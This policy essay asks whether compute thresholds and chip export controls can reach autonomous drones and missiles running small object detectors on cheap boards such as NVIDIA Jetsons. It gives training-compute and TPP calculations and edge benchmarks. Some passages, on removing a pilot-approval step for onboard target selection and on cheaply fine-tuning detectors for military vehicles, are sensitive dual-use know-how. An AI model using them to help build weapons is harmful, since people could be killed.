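# Compute thresholds, chip export controls and autonomous weapons that run on cheap onboard processors

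## Compute thresholds, chip export controls and small onboard processors

In AI policy, compute means the computation used to train or run an AI model, or the hardware that supplies it. Governments regulate advanced AI partly through compute. Several laws place duties on developers once training a model takes more than a set amount of computation, known as a compute threshold, and US export rules restrict foreign sales of the most powerful AI chips. Officials wrote these rules with very large models and data centres in mind. Over the same years, armed forces have begun to fit drones and missiles with embedded processors, also called edge hardware, which are small, low-power computers built into a device. Some cost a few hundred dollars and, with suitable software, can find a vehicle in a camera image and steer the weapon towards it. Whether compute-based rules can cover such weapons depends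 on what the rules measure and how much computation the weapons need.

### Training and inference

Training a model and using it require very different amounts of computation. In training, a program repeatedly feeds the model examples, measures its errors and adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its output). Inference runs the finished model on new input, such as a question or a frame of video. Training compute is usually measured in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

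Take Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that Meta released in 2024. A common rule of thumb for such models puts training at six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text, and inference at two operations per parameter for every token of output. Meta trained this one on about 15 trillion tokens, so:

- training: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 7 × 10^23 FLOP
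- inference: 2 × (8 × 10^9) ≈ 1.6 × 10^10 FLOP per token

That is a ratio of about 45 trillion to one. The American chip company NVIDIA reports that the same model runs on its Jetson Orin Nano Super, a palm-sized computer for robots. At the board's full speed, roughly 33 trillion operations a second, the arithmetic for one token takes half a millisecond. Reading the parameters out of memory takes longer and limits output to about 25 tokens a second at best. Training the model on that board at full speed would take about 700 years.

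A developer pays to train a model once, and anyone who holds the resulting file can copy it onto any number of machines. Developers can also shrink a model after the expensive training is done, for instance by distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. So a rule that applies to the training run may have no effect on the devices that later run the model.

### Why regulators chose compute

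*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the case for regulating AI through its hardware. Chips are physical objects, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are information that spreads by copying. The case rests on four properties of the hardware.

Compute is detectable, because a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips in one place. The biggest clusters draw tens of megawatts, and their buildings can cover several football fields. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas nobody can recall a published algorithm. It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed in a specification. Its supply is also concentrated, since a single company makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips and a handful of firms dominate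 other steps, such as designing chips and building the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. These steps are chokepoints, meaning stages of supply with so few providers that controlling them controls the product.

Compute is also a rough measure of what a general model can do. The training compute of notable models doubled about every six months after 2010, a 350-million-fold rise in thirteen years, and their abilities rose with it. Before a model exists to be tested, a regulator can at least ask how big its training run will be.

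All of this describes data centres, and Sastry and colleagues use the term "AI chips" only for data-centre hardware. An embedded processor keeps some of the four properties. A seller can still withhold it, and its data sheet still lists its speed. But it draws about as much power as a light bulb, so satellite images and electricity bills won't reveal it. Most AI compute now goes to inference because popular services answer enormous numbers of requests, which makes a large AI service nearly as conspicuous as a training run. A drone runs inference for only one user during one flight, so its computing is much harder to detect.

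The paper acknowledges this limit. It identifies specialised military AI as a small-scale use of compute that probably needs other approaches, and lists narrow models with dangerous capabilities and low compute needs among the weaknesses of the whole method. It also recommends leaving small-scale compute out of governance altogether, largely to protect privacy and ordinary commerce. The gap around small weapons was therefore deliberate and defensible, because a regime that tracked every processor able to run a vision model would have to track phones, cars and doorbell cameras.

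### The thresholds in law

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). These provisions have applied since August 2025.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP, and counts the compute used in later fine-tuning. Developers of models above that threshold must publish safety information about new models and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, uses the same threshold and takes effect in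 January 2027.

That number comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required companies to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations and to share their safety test results. It set a much lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, on the reasoning that a fairly small model could be dangerous in that field. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The lower threshold is a precedent of sorts for weapons, but neither the EU nor the two states have set a comparable one for military models.

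Lowering the compute thresholds would not bring a drone's software under these laws without other changes. The threshold duties in Europe and California apply to general-purpose or "foundation" models, so a model that only detects vehicles falls outside them however much compute was used to train it. The EU Act also excludes systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. All of these regimes rely on developers to report their own figures. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lack an independent technical means of checking reported training compute, or of detecting developers who use distillation to get round a threshold.

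### Export rules that rate chips by performance

Export controls act on the hardware instead of the model. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later it rewrote the test in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which rates a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP:

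TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can perform each second. These steps make up most of a neural network's computation. Each counts as two operations, so "2 × MacTOPS" is usually the figure in trillions of operations per second (TOPS) that manufacturers print on the data sheet. In practice, TPP is therefore TOPS times bit length. The main limit is a TPP of 4,800, which a chip reaches with 600 TOPS at 8 bits or 300 at 16 bits. NVIDIA's H100, the standard data-centre chip of 2023, has a TPP of about 15,800.

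To apply the formula to a small processor, the exporter adds up the performance of all its processing units. If the score differs by bit length, the highest one counts. The formula uses only "dense" speed, but advertisements often quote a "sparse" speed, which is about twice as high because it assumes that the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zero.

The rule also covers chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their performance per square millimetre is high enough, which makes it harder to get round the limit by buying many smaller chips. But a note exempts chips under 4,800 TPP that the maker neither designs nor markets for data centres. So only the 4,800 threshold matters for a robot's computer, and the small Jetson board's TPP is about a twentieth of that.

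A rule of this type is a performance-based control, meaning it restricts a chip because the chip is powerful. Its strictness has varied with policy. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* reports that since 15 January 2026, BIS has reviewed exports to China of chips such as the NVIDIA H200 case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, one condition is that the total processing performance (TPP) of chips sent abroad may not exceed half that of chips sent to customers in the United States for use there.

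Chinese companies had been able to use restricted chips without importing them, by renting time in data centres elsewhere. In November 2026 BIS tightened the controls to stop buyers from getting round existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries" (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides a total of more than 12,000,000 TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot split a customer's work between buildings to stay under the limit.

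The same rule formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS had declined to enforce since that May. This included an export control on the parameters of the most advanced closed models, which BIS had created to restrict trained models as well as chips. The remaining performance-based controls apply to data-centre hardware. Remote access could matter while a weapon's model is being trained, if its developers rent large amounts of compute, but the model needs no rented compute once it runs on the drone.

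### Export rules that depend on the destination

A destination-based control restricts goods, including ordinary ones, because of where they are going. Performance-based rules also depend partly on location. For example, guidance from BIS (2026) confirms that the licence requirement for advanced chips depends on where the buyer is headquartered as well as on the shipping address. But a performance-based rule allows exports of weak chips to China, which a destination-based rule would block regardless of the chips' speed.

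The controls on Russia are based on destination. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States has required a licence to send Russia or Belarus anything on its main export control list. By 2023 it had extended the requirement to three entire chapters of the customs tariff, covering machinery and computers, electrical equipment, and instruments. The EU, the United Kingdom, Japan and other allies imposed their own restrictions. Even a washing machine microcontroller can therefore need a licence for export to Russia when it would not need one for China.

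The United States, the EU, the United Kingdom and Japan keep a shared list of the goods that Russia most wants for its weapons, because nobody can inspect every shipment of ordinary electronics. Since February 2024, this Common High Priority List has contained 50 six-digit customs codes, in four tiers. Tier 1 consists of four codes for integrated circuits, including processors and memory, because Russian precision weapons depend on them and Russia makes few of its own. Tier 2 adds goods such as radio navigation equipment and certain capacitors. The lower tiers cover other electronic parts, bearings and machine tools.

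The bans are in each government's own sanctions, not in the list, which helps exporters, banks and customs officers decide which goods to check most closely. Its categories are very broad. The customs code for processors, for example, covers both two-dollar controllers and data-centre chips. A control based on destination doesn't need to distinguish between them.

Destination-based rules are hard to enforce. An exporter can determine a chip's TPP from its data sheet, but to apply a destination-based rule it has to know where the goods will end up after every resale. Cheap parts pass through many distributors, which creates many opportunities for diversion, the passing of legally sold goods to a buyer or country barred from receiving them.

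### The Jetson Orin family

NVIDIA's Jetson Orin computers are a good example of embedded processors because the company publishes so much about them and investigators have found Jetson boards in weapons. The cheapest current kit costs $399, draws 7 to 25 watts and offers 67 sparse TOPS, according to NVIDIA's *Jetson Orin Nano Super Developer Kit* listing. *NVIDIA Unveils the Jetson Orin Nano Super*, on the hardware site Hackster, gives the dense figure as 33 TOPS. The AGX Orin, at the top of the family, reaches 275 TOPS by NVIDIA's count and has up to 64 gigabytes of memory.

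Prices for these processors have recently risen. JetsonHacks' *August 2026 Newsletter* (2026), written for hobbyists and engineers, reports that the small kit launched at $499 in 2023, dropped to $249 in December 2024, and rose to $399 in 2026. The AGX Orin kit went from $1,999 to $3,499 in the latest round of increases. Notebookcheck reported that even the old Jetson Nano module, which is unchanged, doubled from $99 to $199. These increases are large for a student but add very little to the cost of building a missile.

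NVIDIA sells its Jetson hardware as developer kits, for writing and testing software, and as bare modules, for building into products. The *Jetson FAQ* says that a module comes with no software on it. The buyer mounts it on a circuit board they choose and loads whatever software they have written, so nothing in the module ties it to a civilian purpose.

Most uses of these processors are civilian. NVIDIA (2026) counts more than 3 million developers on its robotics software. Wing, Alphabet's drone delivery company, uses the Orin Nano Super in its fleet. Matic, which makes home cleaning robots, is adopting the successor, the Orin Nano 2, due in the first half of 2027 with 78 TOPS and twice the inference speed. A delivery drone's computer has to recognise a back garden and keep the drone on course towards it while running on a small battery, and a weapon designer wants much the same capabilities.

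US export controls on hardware like the Jetson depend almost entirely on the destination and little on AI performance. NVIDIA's FAQ lists every Jetson module and kit under export classification 5A992.c, which covers mass-market goods containing encryption. The performance-based rules would move such a product to a stricter entry only if its chip met the limits for advanced AI chips. The BIS rule also has a separate entry for otherwise unlisted chips of 8 TOPS or more, a level the smallest Orin easily exceeds. But both that entry and 5A992.c carry only "anti-terrorism" controls, which on their own affect a few heavily sanctioned countries. NVIDIA has listed China among the sales regions for Orin modules, and Ukraine for some of them, but not Russia.

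### Remote piloting, last-leg guidance and onboard target selection

"AI drone" and "autonomous drone" are loose terms, and people apply them to machines that need very different amounts of onboard computing.

In remote piloting, a person watches live video from the drone and flies it all the way to the target over a radio link or fibre-optic cable. The onboard computer only has to keep the aircraft stable, which a microcontroller costing a few dollars can do. If jamming cuts the radio link, the pilot loses control of the drone.

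Last-leg guidance is onboard software that steers a drone to a target a human has already chosen. The pilot flies the drone within sight of a vehicle and marks the vehicle on the screen. The software then tracks that patch of the image from frame to frame and steers the drone into the vehicle, even if the link to the pilot fails. Jamming tends to be worst close to the target, so this was the first task that justified the cost of a more capable processor.

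With onboard target selection, the drone's software picks the target and no human confirms the choice after launch. The software searches each frame for the kinds of object it was trained to recognise, selects one and attacks. The drone needs no communications link after take-off, but its recognition has to be more dependable because no human can catch an error such as mistaking a tractor for a tank. That may require a larger model or better sensors.

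The difference between last-leg guidance and onboard target selection can be a single step in the software. Some guidance systems already detect likely targets and show them to the pilot for approval. If a programmer removes the approval step, the same drone with the same processor selects its own targets. This change matters a great deal in law and ethics, but it does not alter the board's TOPS, its TPP or the model's training FLOP.

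## How far onboard autonomy lies below the compute limits

Public documents give enough detail to calculate how far a drone's software and processor fall below the legal limits. Legal duties for software depend on training compute and begin at 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 in California and New York. The US export limit for processors is a TPP of 4,800. Armies rarely publish their models, but a civilian detector that anyone can download and retrain is a reasonable substitute.

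### Training a small object detector

An object detector is a model that draws boxes around the things in an image and labels them. YOLO is a popular family of detectors for cheap hardware. The smallest current model from the company Ultralytics, YOLO26n, has 2.4 million parameters, about one for every 3,300 in Llama 3.1 8B. The training compute of such a network is roughly:

operations per image × 3 × images × passes

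A pass is one trip through all the training images. The factor of 3 accounts for processing each image and then working out how to adjust the network's parameters, which takes about twice as much computation as the processing.

Ultralytics lists 5.5 billion operations per image for this model. According to Ultralytics' *YOLO26 Training Recipe*, training had two stages: 150 passes over Objects365, a public collection of about 600,000 labelled photographs, and then 245 passes over COCO, which has about 118,000. So:

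- Objects365: (5.5 × 10^9) × 3 × 600,000 × 150 ≈ 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP
- COCO: (5.5 × 10^9) × 3 × 118,000 × 245 ≈ 0.5 × 10^18 FLOP
- total: about 2 × 10^18 FLOP

That is 5 million times below the EU threshold and 50 million times below the American ones. The figure is almost the same for an older model, YOLOv8n (2023), which needs 8.7 billion operations per image by Ultralytics' count. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) puts the standard training schedule for such detectors at roughly 600 passes over COCO. On that schedule, training YOLOv8n takes 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP.

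*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million. At that rate, training the detector costs $1.40. The small Jetson board that would need about 700 years to train Llama 3.1 8B could train the detector in 17 hours at full speed. Real runs take several times longer and cost more, because a small network leaves much of a chip idle, but a student with a gaming PC could do one.

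The estimate is probably too low. Ultralytics notes that its published operation counts leave out a branch of the network that exists only during training. The company also chose its training settings by evolutionary search, training many variants and keeping the best. Even if that search took a thousand complete runs, the total would be 2 × 10^21 FLOP, or 1/5,000 of the EU threshold.

A weapons developer does not need to repeat any of this. The usual method is to download the finished model and fine-tune it, which means continuing the training briefly on new pictures. A hundred passes over 10,000 pictures of military vehicles would take about 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP, or about eight minutes on the small Jetson at full speed, and the computing would almost certainly cost less than the pictures.

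### Counting the large model behind the small one

Many newer detectors build on a large, general vision model that someone else has trained. Jocher and colleagues list this dependence among the drawbacks of rival designs. If a regulator also counted the compute used to train that model, the detector's total would be far higher.

Take DINOv3, which Meta released in August 2025. Its largest version has 6.7 billion parameters and learned from 1.7 billion unlabelled images, and Meta then distilled it into smaller models, some of them suitable for embedded processors. Meta reported 61,440 hours of work on H100 chips. Even if every chip had run for the whole of that time at its top 8-bit speed, nearly 2,000 trillion operations a second, the total would be:

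61,440 × 3,600 × (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP

This is still about 23 times below the EU threshold and 230 times below the American ones, but the gap has shrunk from a factor of millions to a factor of tens. Whether a small model is close to a threshold therefore depends heavily on whether the law counts the compute used to train the models it was derived from. A vision model a few dozen times larger than DINOv3 would exceed 10^25 FLOP.

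DINOv3 would probably fall outside the EU's duties anyway. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. DINOv3 instead converts a picture into a list of numbers for other software to use. If the duties did apply, they would fall on Meta, which trained the large model. A company that downloaded one of the small models derived from it for use in a drone would have nothing to report.

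### The TPP of a Jetson

The Jetson Orin NX sits in the middle of NVIDIA's Orin family. NVIDIA advertises 157 TOPS for the 16-gigabyte version at its highest power setting. That is a sparse figure, so the export formula takes half of it:

TPP = 78.5 × 8 = 628

The result is about an eighth of the 4,800 limit. An exporter who used the sparse speed by mistake would get 1,256, still well below the limit.

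The AGX Thor, from the generation NVIDIA launched in August 2025, comes much closer to the limit. NVIDIA advertises 2,070 trillion operations a second, again sparse, at a precision of only 4 bits. Halving that to get the dense figure gives 1,035, and multiplying by 4 gives a TPP of 4,140, or 86% of the limit. Thor draws up to 130 watts and its developer kit cost $3,499 at launch, so it suits a humanoid robot or a large vehicle better than a cheap attack drone. But a successor only 16% faster would exceed the limit, and the exemption for chips not meant for data centres ends at the same TPP.

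NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a graphics card made for video games, has a TPP of about 5,285 and came under the controls in 2023. NVIDIA then released a slightly slower version for China, the 4090 D, whose TPP of about 4,700 is below the limit. BIS also offers a licence exception for chips above the limit that their makers don't sell for data centres, and the exporter only has to notify the agency beforehand. Such exceptions do not extend to sanctioned countries such as Russia, Belarus and Iran (Federal Register, 2024).

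In January, BIS introduced case-by-case review for exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second (Federal Register, 2026). It will therefore consider allowing China to buy chips with 33 times the TPP of an Orin NX.

### What a lower limit would catch

YOLO26n needs 5.5 billion × 30 = 165 billion operations a second, or 0.165 TOPS, to process 30 frames a second. At 8 bits, that is a TPP of 1.3. The actual requirement is higher because no chip is perfectly efficient, and larger models or higher-resolution cameras also raise it. Still, Ultralytics reports that the model takes 39 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor with no AI hardware, or about 26 images a second.

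A limit meant to stop drones from recognising vehicles would have to be extremely low. Even a limit meant only for the current Jetsons would also cover many other devices. The scores in the table below come from applying the export formula to manufacturers' published speeds. Apple doesn't state the precision behind its figure, so the table assumes 8 bits.

| Device | Published speed | Approximate TPP |
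|---|---|---|
| Jetson Nano (2019) | 0.47 trillion operations a second at 16 bits | 8 |
| Jetson Orin Nano Super | 33 TOPS dense | 264 |
| iPhone 15 Pro, AI processor only | 35 TOPS | 280 |
| Laptop meeting Microsoft's minimum for a "Copilot+ PC" | 40 TOPS | 320 |
| PlayStation 5 | 10.3 trillion operations a second at 32 bits | 330 |
| Tesla's 2019 driving computer, each of two chips | 74 TOPS | 590 |
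| Jetson Orin NX | 157 TOPS sparse | 628 |
| PlayStation 5 Pro | 300 TOPS | 2,400 |
| Jetson AGX Thor | 2,070 trillion operations a second at 4 bits, sparse | 4,140 |
| **Current US limit** | | **4,800** |

A limit of 600 would cover the Orin NX and the newer PlayStation but not the Orin Nano. A limit of 250 would cover the Orin Nano, along with recent iPhones, laptops, games consoles and cars already on the road. The original Jetson Nano would fall below both limits.

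An agency that had to license phones would spend nearly all its time on them. The present rules are workable partly because they cover so few chips, sold to so few customers. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

In a sense the United States already has a limit this low, in the BIS entry for chips of 8 TOPS or more. The entry classifies ordinary chips by speed, but whether a sale needs a licence depends on the destination. Requiring one for every destination would probably have put much of the electronics trade under licence.

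### Military exemptions

Lowering the compute threshold would not bring a system under the AI Act if it is used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, because the Act excludes such systems. The exclusion covers private companies as well as armies. The Act's preamble justifies it on the grounds that national security remains the responsibility of the member states and that public international law is a better framework for AI in warfare.

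The Act exempts only systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells the same detection system to farmers and to an army, the civilian version stays within the Act. If a police force starts using a military system, that use falls within the Act too. The provider of a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP also keeps its duties when an army is one of many customers. But a detector that an arms maker trains for its own missile is exempt whether the training took 10^15 or 10^25 FLOP.

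California's law has no general exemption for weapons, but its definitions have a similar effect. Large developers must publish plans that address "catastrophic risk", meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. One part of the definition seems to fit autonomous weapons well, since it covers a model that acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be murder if a person did it. However, the law excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, which presumably includes military operations. A small drone that destroys one vehicle is also unlikely to harm 50 people.

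Export controls apply to weapons too, and they are often stricter when the foreign buyer is military. But they govern what leaves a country, so they don't limit what that country's own forces install in their drones.

If the EU cut its threshold to 10^17 FLOP and dropped the requirement that a model be general-purpose, the developer of a detector used to count sheep would have to meet the duties, while a missile maker using the same network and training compute would be exempt.

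### Criticism of compute thresholds

In proposing to govern AI through compute, Sastry and colleagues concede that their measures could not reliably reach the hardware needed to create low-compute specialised models or run a few copies of them. Their example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which surpassed human ability with fewer than 10^23 operations, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. They expect many AI capabilities, including risky ones, to become achievable on hardware outside any control, and hope that society will use the larger, governable computers to prepare defences in time.

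*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) calls the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker, a computer scientist, argues that compute is a poor guide even among language models. Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM 176B, although the larger model in each pair had more than twenty times as many parameters. Better data and training methods made up the difference. Hooker also points out that no government justified its choice of 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number.

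Detectors show the same trend on a much smaller scale. On COCO's standard accuracy measure, which runs from 0 to 100, YOLOv8n scores 37.3 and the newer YOLO26n scores 40.9. YOLO26n also needs 37% fewer operations per image. By the estimates above, the two models took about the same amount of compute to train, so a regulator tracking only training compute would have missed the improvement.

Hooker's two remedies wouldn't bring autonomous weapons under the rules, though. The first is a threshold that moves each year to cover a fixed share of the newest models, but a drone's detector would rank near the bottom of those models by compute. The second is a risk index that combines several measures of a model. The index could in principle include military use, but the developer's intention is not a property of the model, and the last few minutes of training can determine whether the same network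 detects tanks or tractors.

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examine ways to get a more capable model without more training compute, and suggest how regulators should adjust their counts to repair the thresholds. Training a model with the help of an existing one, for instance by distillation, might take up to ten times less compute. Enlarging a trained model instead of starting from scratch saves 20–76%. Using a hundred to a thousand times more compute for inference, so that the model works longer on each problem, can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute.

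If a regulator credited the YOLO26n detector with all of these savings at once, which would be far too generous, the multipliers would be about 10, 4 and 100. The adjusted total would be about 8 × 10^21 FLOP, still some 1,200 times below the EU threshold. The loopholes therefore matter for a company with a model just under the threshold, but not for a drone's software.

The inference loophole is poorly suited to drones. Ord (2025) calculates in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might perform like one trained with 10^27 if it used 10,000 times more inference. Extra inference helps most with problems that benefit from long, methodical reasoning, such as mathematics. A drone closing on a moving vehicle has a small battery and a few hundredths of a second to process each frame, so it can do little extra inference.

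### The case that small models need rules of their own

In the position paper *Small models, big threats* (January 2026), Puri, a researcher at RAND, used the public scores of more than 5,000 language models and found that the size needed to reach a given score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri also estimated the compute needed for various digital attacks, including disinformation campaigns and voice-cloning fraud, and found that ten V100s, data-centre chips from 2017 that need no export licence, would have been enough for any of them.

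Lowering the limits enough to stop the attacks would also stop ordinary work. Puri ran the same estimates for ordinary uses, including protein research, call-centre transcription and object recognition in self-driving cars, and all of them needed more compute than the attacks did.

Puri's attacks are all digital, so the paper is only indirect evidence about weapons. The paper also acknowledges that language-model scores are easy to inflate. But its comparison with self-driving cars applies well to drones, because the vision systems of both perform almost the same task. The car's system has to be better, since it must notice pedestrians, signs and cyclists at once, for years, without a serious mistake.

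Puri concedes that for some threats, including drone swarms, more compute means more harm, so measuring compute should limit them. About 45,000 drones with an Orin Nano Super each would together carry 12,000,000 TPP, the amount at which the November 2026 rule on remote access begins to apply to a data centre. But the drones' processors would be scattered through warehouses and front-line units, and an army could buy them in small lots over several years. To count them, a government would need records of individual small chips, or locks built into them.

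Of the alternatives Puri lists, testing models for dangerous capabilities has the most support among critics of thresholds. It works badly for detectors. A test could show that a model recognises vehicles from the air, but traffic monitoring and disaster relief require the same ability.

### What the thresholds are for

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that the thresholds serve a different purpose. Heim and Koessler describe them as an "initial filter" for general-purpose models. A regulator can use compute to choose the few models that deserve a closer look, then test them to decide on safeguards. In their view, Hooker's criticism misrepresents how existing laws use the thresholds. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends the same approach on the grounds that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute.

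Sastry and colleagues also distinguish absolute from relative ability. The compute needed to match any particular model falls every year, so compute controls gradually stop restricting a fixed level of ability. The compute needed to build the best model of the year has kept rising, though, so a regulator can still find the leading developers. This argument is persuasive for dangers that appear first in the most capable systems, but recognising a truck has not required such a system for many years.

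The same reasoning creates pressure to raise the thresholds. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, about 20 models had crossed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024, and the Commission can amend the threshold. Heim and Koessler observe that the price of compute halves roughly every two years, which brings smaller firms within the rules and gives regulators more models to examine. They also see a reason to lower the thresholds, since better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less compute. But if the EU had raised its threshold at the same rate as the compute used in frontier training runs, which they say grew about fourfold a year, it would have risen from 10^25 FLOP in mid-2024 to roughly 3 × 10^26 by the end of 2026. The small detector would then be about 160 million times below the threshold.

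I would accept this defence for what it covers.

Heim and Koessler accept that some low-compute models are dangerous, and expect rules on particular applications to deal with them. This assumption is the weakness in their argument. In the EU, the AI Act contains both the compute threshold and the rules on applications, and its military exemption applies to both. Rules for weapons would have to come from somewhere else, such as arms control or the laws of war.

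### Whether frontier compute matters upstream

Compute rules might still affect these weapons while their models are being developed. Much larger models may have improved a detector with 2.4 million parameters by training it, generating its training images, running its simulations or writing its code. If so, a government that controlled frontier compute would also have some influence over weapons that run small models. The preamble to the EU's AI Act counts one such contribution, "synthetic data generation", towards a model's cumulative training compute. Heim and Koessler, who quote the preamble, would prefer to count only the main training run.

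There is good evidence that small language models depend on larger ones. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the EU threshold, and used it to improve the smaller ones in the final stages of their training. These include the 8-billion-parameter model that runs on the small Jetson. A weapon that had to interpret spoken orders or reason about an ambiguous scene might use such a model, and would then depend partly on a training run that regulators can see.

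The evidence is weaker for detectors. YOLO26n learned from photographs labelled by people, without a large model as its teacher, and Jocher and colleagues report that the YOLO26 family matches or beats rivals that rely on large pretrained models. They did adapt a training method called Muon from language-model research, but it was already published and using it required no frontier compute. A related version of their detector, which can search for objects described in words, relies on a separate text model and software-generated labels.

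Machine labelling needs little compute. Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters labels a million images and processes 1,500 tokens for each. By the usual rule of two operations per parameter per token, that takes about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, or 50,000 times less than the EU threshold. Training the large model would add far more, but its developer has already done that and doesn't need to know what later users do with the labels.

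Training in simulation can also take little compute. Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich, beat human champions in 2023 using a control network that its developers had trained mostly in simulation. They reported 50 minutes of training on a computer with one gaming graphics card, which could have performed at most about 10^17 operations in that time. Racing through known gates is easier than finding a hidden vehicle, and realistic simulated battlefields would take much more compute, but ten thousand times as much would still be only 10^21 operations.

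The contribution of AI-written code is harder to assess. The best coding models come from very large training runs, and a small drone company could plausibly save months by using them. But programmers were writing detectors and tracking software long before such models existed, so the models affect the speed and cost of building the weapon more than whether it can be built. Researchers could test this by giving similar teams the same guidance problem, allowing only some of them to use frontier models, and comparing the results in flight.

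Even if onboard detectors depended heavily on large models for their training, today's rules would do little to control them. The threshold laws don't forbid a customer to use a model's output to train a detector. Export controls can slow a country's own frontier training, but its weapons developers can download capable models that others have released. To control this stage, governments would have to restrict access to the large models before release, to prevent a use that looks much like ordinary computer vision.

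## What tests show small processors can do

A board that costs a few hundred dollars is, by calculation, fast enough to find vehicles in live video. Civilian researchers have timed such boards processing drone footage and detecting fruit, fish and licence plates, and their results mostly agree with the calculation. However, real boards can run well below their rated speed. *Pagoda* (2025) measured a peak of 14.7 trillion 32-bit operations a second on NVIDIA's AGX Orin, which is rated at 42 trillion. The TPP formula uses rated speeds, so it can overstate a board's actual speed.

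### Object detection

The usual accuracy score for a detector, mean average precision (mAP), rises as the detector finds more objects and raises fewer false alarms. The loose version counts a predicted box as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. COCO's standard version is stricter and averages the scores for ten overlap requirements from 50% to 95%.

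*A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring* (2026) gives the most complete figures on speed and power. The researchers trained YOLO detectors on VisDrone, a set of drone images from 14 Chinese cities, and timed them on a Jetson Orin NX in several power modes. The reported wattages are the upper limit for each mode, so the board may have drawn less.

Two other papers used the cheaper Orin Nano. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) reports 1,000 timed runs of a detector for small objects in aerial pictures. The system in *Decoupling Ego-Motion from Target Dynamics via Dual-Interval Motion Cues for UAV Detection* (2026) also corrects for the movement of the drone's own camera.

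Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Vendor-Guided Optimizations on Edge NPUs*, tested four neural processing units (NPUs), processors built for neural-network arithmetic. They ran 5,000 COCO pictures through each, one at a time, using the vendor's recommended software, and timed each run from loading the picture to producing the final bounding boxes. They left out power use because the platforms report it differently. *Does YOLO26 Truly Offer Advantages Over Its Predecessors for Edge Deployment?* (2026) timed detectors for fish farms on a Raspberry Pi 5, a popular hobbyist computer, with no accelerator.

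| Processor | Detector | Accuracy (mAP) | Frames a second | Watts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin NX, 10 W mode | YOLO11n (small) | 37.6 loose, VisDrone | 43.7 | 10 (cap) |
| Jetson Orin NX, 40 W mode | YOLO11n (small) | 37.6 loose, VisDrone | 93.5 | 40 (cap) |
| Jetson Orin NX, 10 W mode | YOLO11m (medium) | 46.3 loose, VisDrone | 11.5 | 10 (cap) |
| Jetson Orin NX, 40 W mode | YOLO11m (medium) | 46.3 loose, VisDrone | 29.5 | 40 (cap) |
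| Jetson Orin Nano | LAF-YOLOv10 | 2.9 points above YOLO11n, loose | 24.3 | 11.4 (peak) |
| Jetson Orin Nano | YOLOv8n with motion correction | under 30.3 loose, VisDrone video | 36.8 | not given |
| Hailo-8 | YOLOv5m (medium) | 39.2 strict, COCO | 36 | not measured |
| Hailo-10H | YOLOv5m (medium) | 42.8 strict, COCO | 30 | not measured |
| DeepX DX-M1 | YOLOv5m (medium) | 43.7 strict, COCO | 19 | not measured |
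| Mobilint Regulus | YOLOv5m (medium) | 43.4 strict, COCO | 10 | not measured |
| Raspberry Pi 5 alone | YOLO26n (small) | not given | 7.5 | not given |

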